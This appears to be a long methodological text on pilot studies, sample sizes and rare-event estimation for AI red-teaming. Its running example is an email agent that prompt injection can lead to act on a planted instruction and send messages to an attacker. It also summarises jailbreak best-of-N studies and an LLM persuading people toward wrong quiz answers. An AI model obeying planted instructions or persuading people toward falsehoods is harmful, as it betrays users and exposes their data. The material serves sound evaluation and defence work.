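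The power analysis concerned an *interaction*, meaning that the difference between people and the model depends on whether the original statement was true. Several attackers worked on the same statements, and the statements were grouped by topic, so the sequences weren't independent. The researchers fitted a multilevel model to a preregistered pilot of 386 sequences. Using both the effects and the variances from that model, they simulated 1,000 datasets for each design and counted how often the interaction had a p-value below 0.05.

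They did this in two ways. The first kept the pilot's topics and statements and changed only the number of attacks on each statement. The second used the 262 statements available for the main study, varied the number of topics, and split the sequences evenly between people and the model.

| Statements used | Attacks per statement | Total sequences | Power for the pilot's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
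| Same as the pilot | 2 | 304 | 76% |
| Same as the pilot | 3 | 456 | 93% |
| Same as the pilot | 4 | 608 | 97% |
| Main-study pool | 2 | 524 | 96% |
| Main-study pool | 3 | 786 | over 99% |
| Main-study pool | 4 | 1,048 | over 99% |

When they set the interaction to zero, the false-positive rate was close to 5% in both versions. Because the pilot may have overestimated the effect, they repeated the simulations with 75%, 50% and 25% of it. With the pilot's statements, 608 sequences were enough for 80% power at three-quarters of the effect, and 1,216 were enough at half. With the larger pool, 524 sequences gave 79% power at three-quarters, and 1,310 gave 87% at half. At a quarter of the effect, no design they tried had acceptable power.

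The researchers weighed these results, allowed for about 10% exclusions and set a target of 650 sequences. They collected 660, half from people and half from the model. They then excluded 52 model sequences with rewrites that were too short, 37 people who failed attention checks, and the 70 human rewrites that independent raters judged least faithful to the original story. These exclusions removed 24% of the sequences, including 32% of the human ones and 16% of the model's, and left 501.

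Pfründer and colleagues note that 501 sequences would still give more than 90% power to detect the pilot's effect. Under the more cautious assumption that the true effect is three-quarters as large, the power would be about 75%, scaling from their simulations. They calculated power at the 5% significance level but also reported results at the stricter 1% level, where the power for the smaller effect would be only a little over 50%.

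None of this mattered for the interaction, which was about 13 standard errors from zero in the main study. People turned 52% of truths into apparent lies and 53% of lies into apparent truths, while the model turned 4% and 91%, respectively. If the pilot's effect had been accurate, the result would have been about 3.5 standard errors from zero, so the pilot greatly underestimated the effect. Shrinking a pilot effect protects only against overestimates. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a discrepancy between the pilot and the main study, which probably also differed in procedure or materials.

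The calculation also covered only one of the study's hypotheses. Another was about how many attempts attackers needed to make truths look like lies. People used 22% more attempts than the model (p = 0.061), which the researchers describe as no difference. A rough 95% interval runs from 1% fewer attempts to 50% more, so the study couldn't settle whether there was a difference. Schubert and colleagues advise basing the sample size on whichever planned test needs the most data. Simulating the tests on attempts as well would have shown whether 650 sequences were enough for those tests.

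### A persuasion study that ignored its pilot's effect

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, relied less on their pilot, which was smaller. In their main study, people answered ten quiz questions while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that argued for a right or wrong answer. Both the quiz takers and the human persuaders could earn money by succeeding. The main outcome was compliance, the percentage of questions on which the quiz taker chose the persuader's answer.

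In the pilot, 35 participants answered five questions each. The researchers used it to check that the software worked and to estimate how often people answered correctly. They knew that 35 people couldn't give a reliable figure for any single question, but they expected the average over all questions to be good enough for planning.

They assumed that the model would raise compliance by 10% and human persuaders by 5%, rather than taking the persuasion effect from the pilot. The difference was equivalent to about 0.27 standard deviations, in line with their aim of detecting a small-to-medium effect. They then simulated 1,000 experiments and counted how often their preregistered test detected the difference. They also varied the number of questions and found that ten per person was an efficient use of the budget.

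In the main study, average compliance was 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6). The comparison included nearly 700 quiz takers, which gave the study roughly 95% power to detect the effect the researchers had assumed, and the observed effect was larger than that.

The assumed 10% and 5% weren't based on a decision, and a critic could ask why a smaller difference would not have mattered. But because they didn't depend on the pilot, noise in data from 35 people couldn't distort the study's target effect. If the researchers had used the pilot's own difference between Claude and human persuaders, that difference would have had a standard error of about a third of a standard deviation, even with all 35 participants split as evenly as possible. That is larger than the effect they were trying to detect.

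## How large should the pilot be, and how should the main budget be divided?

The email team did 100 pilot runs without calculating how many it needed. The right number depends on the pilot's purpose. With 29 runs, a team has a 95% chance of seeing a software fault that affects one run in ten. Estimating a 5% event rate to within 2.5 percentage points takes nearly 300 runs, and a useful estimate of the intraclass correlation takes more.

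### Where the rules of thumb come from

Many researchers use a fixed number instead. Naqvi and colleagues list 12 per group for pilots that estimate a variance, a rule usually credited to Julious (2005). Another common rule, at least 30 in total, is usually traced to Browne (1995).

These rules suit continuous outcomes such as blood pressure, where the pilot has to estimate a standard deviation. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the relative precision of that estimate depends only on the number of observations. With 12 people in each of two groups, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 23% below the estimate to 42% above it, and with a single group of 30, from 20% below to 34% above. Adding a few more people barely narrows the interval, so a small fixed number can seem reasonable. But the main study's required size is proportional to the variance, so after a pilot of 12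 per group, the main study might need anywhere from 40% fewer people than calculated to twice as many.

The precision of an estimated event rate depends on the number of events, and 12 runs may produce none. If the true rate is 5%, a 12-run pilot has a 54% chance of producing no events (0.95^12), and even a 30-run pilot has a 21% chance. If a 12-run pilot does produce an event, the estimated rate is at least 1 in 12, or 8.3%, which is well above the true rate.

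To estimate a rate p to within a margin E, Naqvi and colleagues give the formula n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/E². For a rate near 50% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives the 384 people familiar from opinion surveys. For a 5% rate and the same margin it gives only 73 runs, but the interval would then run from 0% to 10%. For rare events it makes more sense to set the margin as a share r of the rate itself, which turns the formula into

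n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × r²)

| True event rate | Chance of no events in 12 runs | Runs to estimate the rate within ±50% of its value | Runs to estimate it within ±25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 0.1% | 16 | 62 |
| 20% | 7% | 62 | 246 |
| 12% | 22% | 113 | 451 |
| 5% | 54% | 292 | 1,168 |
| 1% | 89% | 1,522 | 6,086 |

When the event rate is low, estimating it to within ±50% takes about 15 events, and estimating it to within ±25% takes about 60. The email pilot's 12 events would give a margin of ±53% if the runs were independent. With the design effect of 2.2, the margin is about ±78%, and reducing it to ±50% would take 248 runs spread over 50 scenarios.

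The formula needs the rate that the pilot is supposed to estimate. One way round this is to base the stopping point on the data as they come in. Buchanan, Elsherif and colleagues (2026) propose setting a minimum sample size, a maximum and a stopping rule based on precision in *Accuracy in parameter estimation and simulation approaches for sample-size planning*. They designed the method for psychology experiments with many test items and suggest starting with a pilot of about 20 to 50 people. In their example, measuring 95% of the items precisely took 55 people for ratings of how concrete a word is and 125 for response times. The email team could stop its pilot at the 15th event or after 300 runs, whichever came first. Stopping at an event makes the observed rate too high by about 6% of its value, which is small compared with a margin of ±50%.

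### Pilots and the intraclass correlation

In *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?*, Eldridge, Costelloe and colleagues (2016) simulated pilots for medical trials that assign whole groups, such as clinics, to a treatment. They concluded that pilots of the usual size are too small to estimate the intraclass correlation well enough to plan the main trial.

The email pilot has the same problem, with an interval for ρ from 0.12 to 0.55. By a standard approximation, narrowing the interval to 0.1 either side of 0.3 would take more than 90 scenarios with 5 runs each, or over 450 pilot runs. Few teams would run that many just to plan one comparison. Qiu's minimum of 15 sources is for predicting how much a benchmark score varies, not for estimating ρ. It is usually cheaper to choose a design that depends less on ρ than to run such a large pilot. Such a design uses few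 repeats per scenario or the same scenarios in both arms.

### Splitting runs between the arms

The plans so far gave both arms the same number of runs. If one arm's outcomes vary more, its event rate is harder to estimate, and moving some runs to it makes the comparison more precise. The best split for separate groups of runs, called *Neyman allocation*, is proportional to the standard deviations:

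share of runs without the filter = s1 / (s1 + s2)

Here s1 = √(p1(1 − p1)) is the standard deviation of a single outcome without the filter, and s2 is the same for the filtered arm. If runs cost more in one arm, the team divides each standard deviation by the square root of that arm's cost per run. An even split has a larger variance than the best one, by a proportion of

(s1 − s2)² / (s1 + s2)²

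With rates of 12% and 6%, the standard deviations are 0.325 and 0.237. To minimize the variance of the estimated difference, the unfiltered arm should get 58% of the runs. An even split raises that variance by about 2%, so the better split would save about 17 of 708 runs.

The gain is larger for a very effective filter. With rates of 12% and 0.5%, the filtered arm's standard deviation falls to 0.071, the unfiltered arm should get 82% of the runs, and an even split needs about 41% more runs in total. The earlier formula gave 66 runs per arm to tell these rates apart, or 132 in total. Neyman allocation would need about 94, but only 17 of those would be filtered runs. The company would learn that the filter works, but 17 runs without an event could not show that the filtered rate is anywhere near 0.5%.

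The team doesn't know the true rates, and using pilot estimates in the formula can badly misallocate the main study's runs. If the pilot's filtered arm has no events, its estimated standard deviation is zero, so the formula assigns that arm no runs in the main study. With a true filtered rate of 6%, a pilot with 20 filtered runs has a 29% chance of producing no events in that arm.

### A more cautious way to use the pilot

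*When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) compares three ways to divide the main study's runs between two arms after a pilot of both: balanced, plug-in and conditional minimax regret. The balanced rule ignores the pilot and splits the runs evenly, and its variance is never more than twice the best possible. The plug-in rule puts the pilot's estimates into Neyman's formula, and there is no limit to how much precision it can lose.

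Yamin's own rule, conditional minimax regret, starts with an interval for each arm's standard deviation. "Regret" is the extra variance compared with the best split for the true standard deviations. For any split, regret is greatest when one arm's standard deviation is at the top of its interval and the other's is at the bottom. Either arm could be the more variable one, and the rule uses the split that gives these two cases equal regret. This split follows Neyman's formula, with the midpoint of each interval in place of the estimated standard deviation. If the intervals are 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.30, the midpoints are 0.30 and 0.20, and the first arm gets 60% of the runs. The rule also gives an upper limit on the regret, which holds in at least 95% of pilots.

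The basic interval is the pilot's standard deviation plus or minus √(8.76/(n − 1)), where n is the number of pilot runs in that arm. Yamin cuts it off at 0 and 0.5, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.5. After a small pilot, the intervals for both arms cover that whole range, so the rule splits the runs evenly. The rule can't depart from an even split until the pilot has at least 72 runs in total.

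Suppose the email pilot had 100 runs in each arm, with 12 events without the filter and none with it. The plug-in rule would assign every run in the main study to the unfiltered arm. The intervals for the standard deviations are 0.03 to 0.50 without the filter and 0 to 0.30 with it, so Yamin's rule would assign 64% of the runs to the unfiltered arm and 36% to the filtered arm. If the true rates are 12% and 0.5%, the variance under Yamin's rule is 14% higher than under the best possible split, compared with 41% higher for an even split.

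#### Results in simulated experiments

Yamin tested the rules on simulated data modelled on four field experiments, which studied deworming in schools, employers' responses to résumés with different names, payments for collecting HIV test results, and reference letters for job seekers. For each pilot size, the table shows the average percentage by which each rule's variance exceeded the lowest possible variance over 500 simulated pilots.

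| Design | Rule | Pilot of 30 | Pilot of 100 | Pilot of 250 | Pilot of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, two arms | Balanced | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| | Plug-in | infinite | infinite | 1.14 | 0.48 |
| | Yamin's | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| HIV results, five arms | Balanced | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| | Plug-in | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0.41 |
| | Yamin's | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.48 | 0.34 |
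| Reference letters, separate groups for men and women | Balanced | 5.59 | 5.59 | 5.59 | 5.59 |
| | Plug-in | 72.13 | 26.01 | 9.27 | 3.86 |
| | Yamin's | 5.59 | 5.59 | 5.38 | 2.94 |

The résumé design is closest to the email experiment, because employers called back 9.7% of applicants in one arm and 6.4% in the other. An "infinite" loss means that at least one of the 500 pilots led the plug-in rule to leave an arm empty. With 15 résumés per arm, about 43% of pilots would have no callbacks in exactly one arm. In this design, the plug-in rule's average power was 50%, while the best split would have had 80%. Guaranteeing each arm at least 10% of the sample removed the infinite losses, but the average loss with a pilot of 30 was still 65%.

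Across all the designs, the basic version of Yamin's rule never averaged more than 0.09 percentage points worse than an even split. Yamin also gives a version for yes-or-no outcomes, which a security team that counts events might try first. It uses exact probabilities and reacts to smaller pilots. In the résumé design, this version did worse than an even split with pilots of 30, 100 and 250, losing 1.52%, 2.10% and 0.95%, respectively.

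In the seven two-arm designs, a perfect rule for dividing the runs would have improved on an even split by at most 0.84%. The email team should therefore split its runs evenly, unless it expects the filter to stop nearly everything. Adapting the split helps more when there are several arms or groups. With several arms, the unfiltered arm should also get extra runs from the start, because every comparison uses it. If two filters share one unfiltered arm and all three arms are equally variable, the unfiltered arm should get 41% of the runs and each filter 29%.

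#### Pilot size for choosing a split

For an experiment with n observations in total, Yamin recommends a pilot of about n^(2/3) observations, split evenly between the arms. That is 72 observations out of 600, 100 out of 1,000 and 466 out of 10,000. Yamin proves that when this plan is combined with the cautious rule, no other plan's worst-case loss shrinks faster as n grows. The proof doesn't show how large the loss is for a particular n.

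The rule covers how to divide runs between arms, but not how many runs are needed to estimate a rate. For a budget of 708 runs, it gives a pilot of 80, or 40 per arm. If the event rate is 12%, 40 independent runs estimate it with a margin of ±84% of its value, which is too wide to be useful for sizing the main study.

A pilot run only to choose the split may not pay for itself either. If the pilot's runs don't count towards the final estimate, Yamin shows that its share of the budget must not exceed

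(s1 − s2)² / (2 × (s1² + s2²))

For rates of 12% and 6%, the limit on the pilot is 2.4% of the budget, or about 16 of 708 runs. With a pilot that small, the basic rule will always divide the main budget evenly, so the team would gain nothing from running it. For rates of 12% and 0.5%, the limit is 29%.

Researchers rarely use pilots to decide how to divide participants between arms. Yamin searched the American Economic Association's trial registry and found that 991 of 10,905 trials first registered between 2016 and 2025 reported a pilot. Only 24 reported using the pilot to set each arm's share, and none of those used a formula based on variance. A language model did most of the classification, and Yamin treats the counts as approximate lower bounds because researchers don't always mention informal pilots.

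### A worked budget

Suppose the company gives the email team $1,250 and wants to test two filters. Writing a scenario costs $10. A usable run costs 50 cents, including lost runs and checking the result. The pilot's 20 scenarios and 100 runs cost $250, which leaves $1,000.

The table compares four ways to spend the main budget. All four use 10 runs per scenario in each arm that includes the scenario. The calculations use the pilot's event rate of 12% and ρ of 0.3, and assume that a filter lowers the rate by the same proportion in every scenario. With two filters, each comparison uses a 2.5% significance level.

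| Design | Scenarios to write | Runs per arm | Minimum detectable drop (points) | Power for a 6-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters, separate scenarios for each arm | 66 | 220 | more than 12 | 16% |
| One filter, separate scenarios for each arm | 66 | 330 | 10.0 | 33% |
| Two filters, same scenarios in all arms | 40 | 400 | 7.5 | 67% |
| One filter, same scenarios in both arms | 50 | 500 | 5.5 | 85% |

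The first design couldn't reliably detect a filter's effect, even if the filter stopped every attack. Using the same scenarios in every arm helps most, because the team writes fewer scenarios per arm and differences between scenarios largely cancel out.

In the last row, the variance of the event rate between scenarios is 0.3 × 0.1056, or about 0.032. If the filter halves every scenario's rate, the drops are half as spread out as the rates, so their variance is a quarter as large, 0.008. Chance variation over 10 runs in each arm adds (0.074 + 0.048)/10, or about 0.012. Dividing the total of 0.020 by 50 scenarios and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.0 points. A 6-point drop is 3.0 standard errors from zero, which gives 85% power.

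The team's best choice is to drop one of the filters, and it should decide which one before seeing any results, perhaps by price. Alternatively, it could ask the company for another $350, since testing both filters with 80% power would take 54 scenarios and $1,350.

The single-filter plan's power changes only modestly if the pilot's estimate of ρ is wrong. It is about 89% if ρ is 0.12 and 79% if ρ is 0.55. The assumption about how the filter works matters more. If the filter stopped every attack in half the scenarios and none in the others, the average drop would still be 6 points, but power would fall to about 68%. The team can't learn from the unfiltered pilot whether the filter's behavior is closer to this pattern or to the one the plan assumes.

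The team could also test only one type of attack, one that succeeds 40% of the time. Detecting a halving of that rate would take 79 independent runs per arm instead of 354. The budget would then have room for both filters, but the result would apply only to that type of attack.

Sometimes it is better not to run the comparison. Suppose the agent worked for four hours on each attempt and the team had 200 run-hours, enough for 25 runs per arm. Fisher's exact test would then need at least 6 events without the filter and none with it for a significant result. If 12% of unfiltered runs produced an event, even a perfect filter would have only a 7% chance of yielding that result, and reusing the same scenarios in both arms wouldn't improve that chance. The team would do better to use the 200 hours for 50 unfiltered runs, which would at least give a rough estimate of how often the attacks succeed.

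## What can be planned when the event is too rare for a pilot to observe?

Suppose the company upgrades the model behind its email agent, and the team repeats the 100-run pilot and sees no events. The team then has no starting rate to put into the sample-size formula. The pilot still puts an upper limit of about 3% on the event rate, but getting that limit below 0.1% would take 2,995 independent runs, all without an event.

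### The upper limit from a clean result

If every run has probability p of producing the event, n independent runs all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 runs, the limit is 2.95%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalized it in a 1983 medical paper, though *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The limit is one-sided, and the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 0 to 3.6%.

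*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) rearranges the formula to choose the size of a pilot. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below p0, a pilot needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p0) runs with no events. The paper's example is a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, we can be 90% confident that the rate with that treatment is below 31%.

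Such a plan works only if no events occur during the study. A system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without an event. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about 0.0075%. The team could instead plan a longer study that allows some events. With about 19,400 runs and up to 12 events allowed, a system at 0.05% would pass 82% of the time and one at 0.1% would pass 5% of the time.

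The limit also assumes independent runs, but the pilot's 100 runs cover only 20 scenarios. A pilot with no events gives no estimate of ρ, the intraclass correlation, so the team has to assume one. If scenario rates follow a Beta distribution with the earlier ρ of 0.3, the limit rises from 2.95% to 4.8%. If the team assumes nothing about ρ, it can count only its 20 scenarios, and the limit is 13.9%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance on reviewing the harms of medical treatments, says that when a study reports no events, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the pilot's scoring rule misses half of the events, the limit doubles.

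Putting a limit on one system's rate is a different task from comparing two systems. Suppose 100 unfiltered runs produce 12 events and 100 filtered runs produce none. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.0003, which is strong evidence that the filter works, even though the filtered rate could still be as high as 3%. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* makes the same point about clinical trials, where researchers often wrongly conclude that they can't compare two arms if one has no events. If neither arm has any events, however, the team has an upper limit for each rate but almost no evidence about which is lower.

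### How far a clean result should shift a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares an unacceptable event rate p with an acceptable rate r × p, where r is usually 0.5. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result at the unacceptable rate divided by its probability at the acceptable one. For n clean runs it is

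[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of the unacceptable rate by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so someone who began with a 50% belief in the higher rate should lower it to 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, that person should lower it to 7%.

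The table shows how many clean runs Kaur calculates are needed to meet different standards of evidence. The last row uses the two-proportion formula to give the number of runs needed to compare two systems.

| Goal | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the unacceptable rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Put a 95% upper limit below the rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
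| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Detect a halving between two systems (runs per arm) | 4,670 | about 47,000 | about 471,000 | about 4.7 million |

The right standard depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator then needs evidence that lowers those odds a hundredfold before approving the release.

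Kaur then supposes that no evaluator can manage more than 100,000 independent trials. With that ceiling, a clean result can't halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. A clean result can cut the odds tenfold only if the rate is at least one in 22,000. For rarer harms, developers would need evidence other than a clean benchmark. The ceiling is a judgement about budgets, but a team running short, cheap agent trials would probably run out of independent scenarios before money.

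The preprint also compares a clean result with a single failure. One event in n runs has a likelihood ratio of

(1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^(n − 1)

With 520 runs and r at 0.5, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure only when p is above about 0.13%. Kaur reports that at a rate of 1% the clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure, but at that rate both results favour the safer hypothesis. A system with a 1% rate would average about five failures in 520 runs, so seeing only one is reassuring. A single failure counts against the system only when p is below about 0.27%, so the clean result outweighs such a failure only when p is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

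### The audit of eight benchmarks

Kaur also calculated whether eight published test suites are large enough to detect a halving of the event rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. HarmBench (400 prompts) had 18.7% and AdvBench 22.6%. These figures are for one-sided tests at the 5% level, and two-sided tests at the same level would give a range of roughly 9% to 47%. At a starting rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power.

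The suites at both ends of the range don't measure how often a model produces harmful output. The XSTest prompts are safe requests that a model might wrongly refuse, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges this and explains that the audit uses only each suite's size. The audit also treats the two models' results as separate samples. In practice both models usually answer the same prompts, so a paired analysis would have more power.

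Suites that are too small for a comparison can still put a useful upper limit on one model's rate. For example, a run of AdvBench with no harmful responses gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57%. Reports often leave out the counts needed for this calculation. In nine developer disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and its unit was unclear. Anthropic's Claude 2 model card reported 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

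All these results assume independent trials. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 similar ones, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 within families, a model with a 1% event rate would have about an 8% chance of producing no events, compared with 0.5% if the prompts were independent. The likelihood ratio of a 1% rate to a 0.5% rate would rise from 0.07 to 0.28, so a result with no events would be weaker evidence against the 1% rate. Kaur discusses this correction, but the main tables leave it out.

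If the expected improvement is larger than a halving, the required number of clean runs falls by at most about half. Cutting the odds of a 0.1% rate tenfold takes 4,602 clean runs when the alternative is half that rate, about 2,560 when it is one-tenth, and about 2,300 when it is zero. Smaller improvements require many more runs, about 23,000 for a 10% reduction. The method also considers only two possible rates at a time, while a real evaluator is unsure across a whole range of rates.

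A benchmark run with no events also puts an upper limit on the event rate only for prompts like those tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

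Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security vendor that may profit if customers decide standard benchmarks aren't enough. But the formulas are simple enough for readers to check, and the preprint defends using benchmarks for common harms.

### Several attempts at each scenario

One way to make a rare event measurable is to run each scenario k times and count the scenarios with at least one event. If every scenario has the same event rate p, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the probability of at least one success as

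1 − (1 − p)^k

If every scenario has a 1% event rate per attempt, 100 attempts will produce the event at least once in 63% of scenarios. If instead one scenario in ten has a 10% rate and the rest have a rate of zero, the mean is still 1%, but 100 attempts will produce the event in only about 10% of scenarios, and more attempts will hardly raise that percentage.

For the same reason, researchers can't calculate the failure rate per run from the share of scenarios that eventually fail. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, in an informal manual check, about 42% of 50 harmful goals had at least one success in 100 attempts, and warns that this kind of success rate doesn't estimate the risk per attempt. The same 42% would fit a mean rate of about 0.5% per attempt if all the goals were equally vulnerable, or 42% if attempts at 21 of the goals always succeeded and attempts at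 the rest never did.

The result also depends on whether the attacker repeats one scenario or tries different ones. At an event rate of 12%, the earlier figure of a 92% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts assumes 20 different scenarios. If the attacker repeats one scenario 20 times, the chance is only about 51%, assuming a Beta distribution with a ρ of 0.3. The team has to decide which attacker it is measuring before it chooses k.

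Repeating attempts within each scenario doesn't reduce the number of runs a comparison needs, either. Suppose every scenario has an event rate of 0.1% and a filter halves it. With 1,000 attempts per scenario, the share of scenarios with at least one event falls from 63% to 39%. Detecting that difference takes 65 scenarios, or 65,000 runs, per arm. Comparing the rates per run takes only 47,000 runs per arm, because it uses the number of events in each scenario rather than just whether one occurred.

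Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one automated attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

### Stronger attacks and intermediate events

A stronger attack raises the event rate directly. If it lifts the rate from 0.1% to 12%, the team again needs 354 runs per arm. The result then applies to the stronger attack, and the filter may work better or worse against ordinary ones. If the agent withstands the stronger attack, that is reassuring about weaker attacks only if they rarely succeed where the stronger one fails.

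An attack with a high success rate is of little use for testing if it succeeds about as often against safe systems as against unsafe ones. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts with no harmful output provide when the choice is between harmful-output rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe systems, its failure would cut the odds by only a third. To estimate the success rate against unsafe systems, an evaluator needs a *positive control*, a model already known to produce the harmful output. A campaign in which each prompt builds on the last counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

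Researchers can also break the rare event into steps. Suppose the email agent begins to act on a planted instruction in 5% of runs, drafts a message to the attacker in 10% of those, and sends it in 20% of those. Multiplying the three rates gives an event rate of 0.1%. With 1,000 runs at each step, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 18%. Running the whole task 3,000 times would produce about three events and a relative standard error of 58%. Matching the stepwise precision would take about 31,000 full runs.

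To do this, the team has to save the agent's state whenever a run reaches a new step and start further runs from there. Only about 50 of the first 1,000 runs would reach the first step, so the next 1,000 would all start from those 50 saved states, and the real error would be larger than 18%. The team could instead report only how often runs reach the first step, which is 5% of the time, but a filter might halve that rate by stopping attacks that would have failed later anyway.

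Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a stepwise method on small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion that a model's top choice would be a particular token. They compared the method with others from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). One of those methods searches for inputs that trigger the output and corrects for having searched, but its estimate is zero if it finds none. Another extrapolates from the model's internal activity, which avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the stepwise method did better than this extrapolation on the one- and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized far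 more, the extrapolation could do better. All these methods are far from applying to an agent that takes many steps, and the stepwise one needs access to the model's internals.

### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Feng and colleagues developed SABER, a method that predicts success over many attempts while allowing scenarios to differ. It has three steps:

1. Run each scenario n times and count the successes.
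2. Fit a Beta distribution to the scenarios' underlying success rates. The fit allows for chance in the counts, so a scenario with no successes doesn't automatically get a rate of zero.
3. Use the fitted distribution to predict the share of scenarios that would succeed at least once in N attempts.

The Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of scenarios that have never succeeded shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). The version that worked best starts from the share S(n) that succeeded within the n observed attempts:

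S(N) = 1 − [1 − S(n)] × (n/N)^α

Suppose 40% of scenarios succeed within 100 attempts. If α is 0.8, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 90%, and if α is 0.2, it is 62%. A low α means that many scenarios have success rates close to zero, so the share that succeed rises slowly with more attempts. Feng and colleagues at one point state this relationship in reverse. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a related result, that success over many attempts follows a power law only if the distribution of single-attempt success rates also follows one near zero. The part of the distribution near zero is the hardest to observe in a small sample.

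To validate SABER, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, for 12 combinations of attack, model and automated judge. They drew 100 attempts per request, predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts, and compared the prediction with the full data. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k gave an average error of 12.04 points, mainly because this formula predicts no success for any request that had none in the sample. Elsewhere, the paper reports average errors for SABER of 1.25 and 1.8 points in what seems to be the same setting, but the 12 individual results average 1.66.

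The largest error was 6 points, when SABER predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Its predictions were too low, the more dangerous direction for a safety estimate, in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. In all 12, at least 72% of requests eventually succeeded, so the validation doesn't cover events that stay rare after 1,000 attempts. The forecasts were also for the same requests that supplied the data and extended the number of attempts only tenfold.

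The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations. The other three tended to have too many requests that almost never or almost always succeeded for the distribution to fit. A Beta distribution can't represent scenarios that never succeed, so SABER predicts 100% success with enough attempts. Feng and colleagues offer a version with a separate share of unbreakable scenarios, but a small sample can hardly estimate that share. A scenario with a rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of producing no events in 100 attempts, so it usually looks the same as one with a rate of zero.

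*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) had this problem when it applied SABER's model to a different attack. Some harmful behaviours succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, and a single Beta distribution couldn't fit both groups. The researchers added to the model a share of behaviours that never succeed, then used the revised model to forecast beyond 100 attempts. They had no data past 100 attempts, so they couldn't test the forecast.

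Kazdan and colleagues tested a similar Beta model a few months before SABER, on coding problems, maths problems and harmful requests. They also checked their forecasts against 10,000 attempts per problem, and they gave more of the sampling budget to problems with few successes. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from the usual method of fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales, which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. But 10,000 attempts can't reliably measure rates below about one in 10,000, so the accuracy of such forecasts for rarer events is unknown. The model also assumes that every attempt at a given problem has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from failures.

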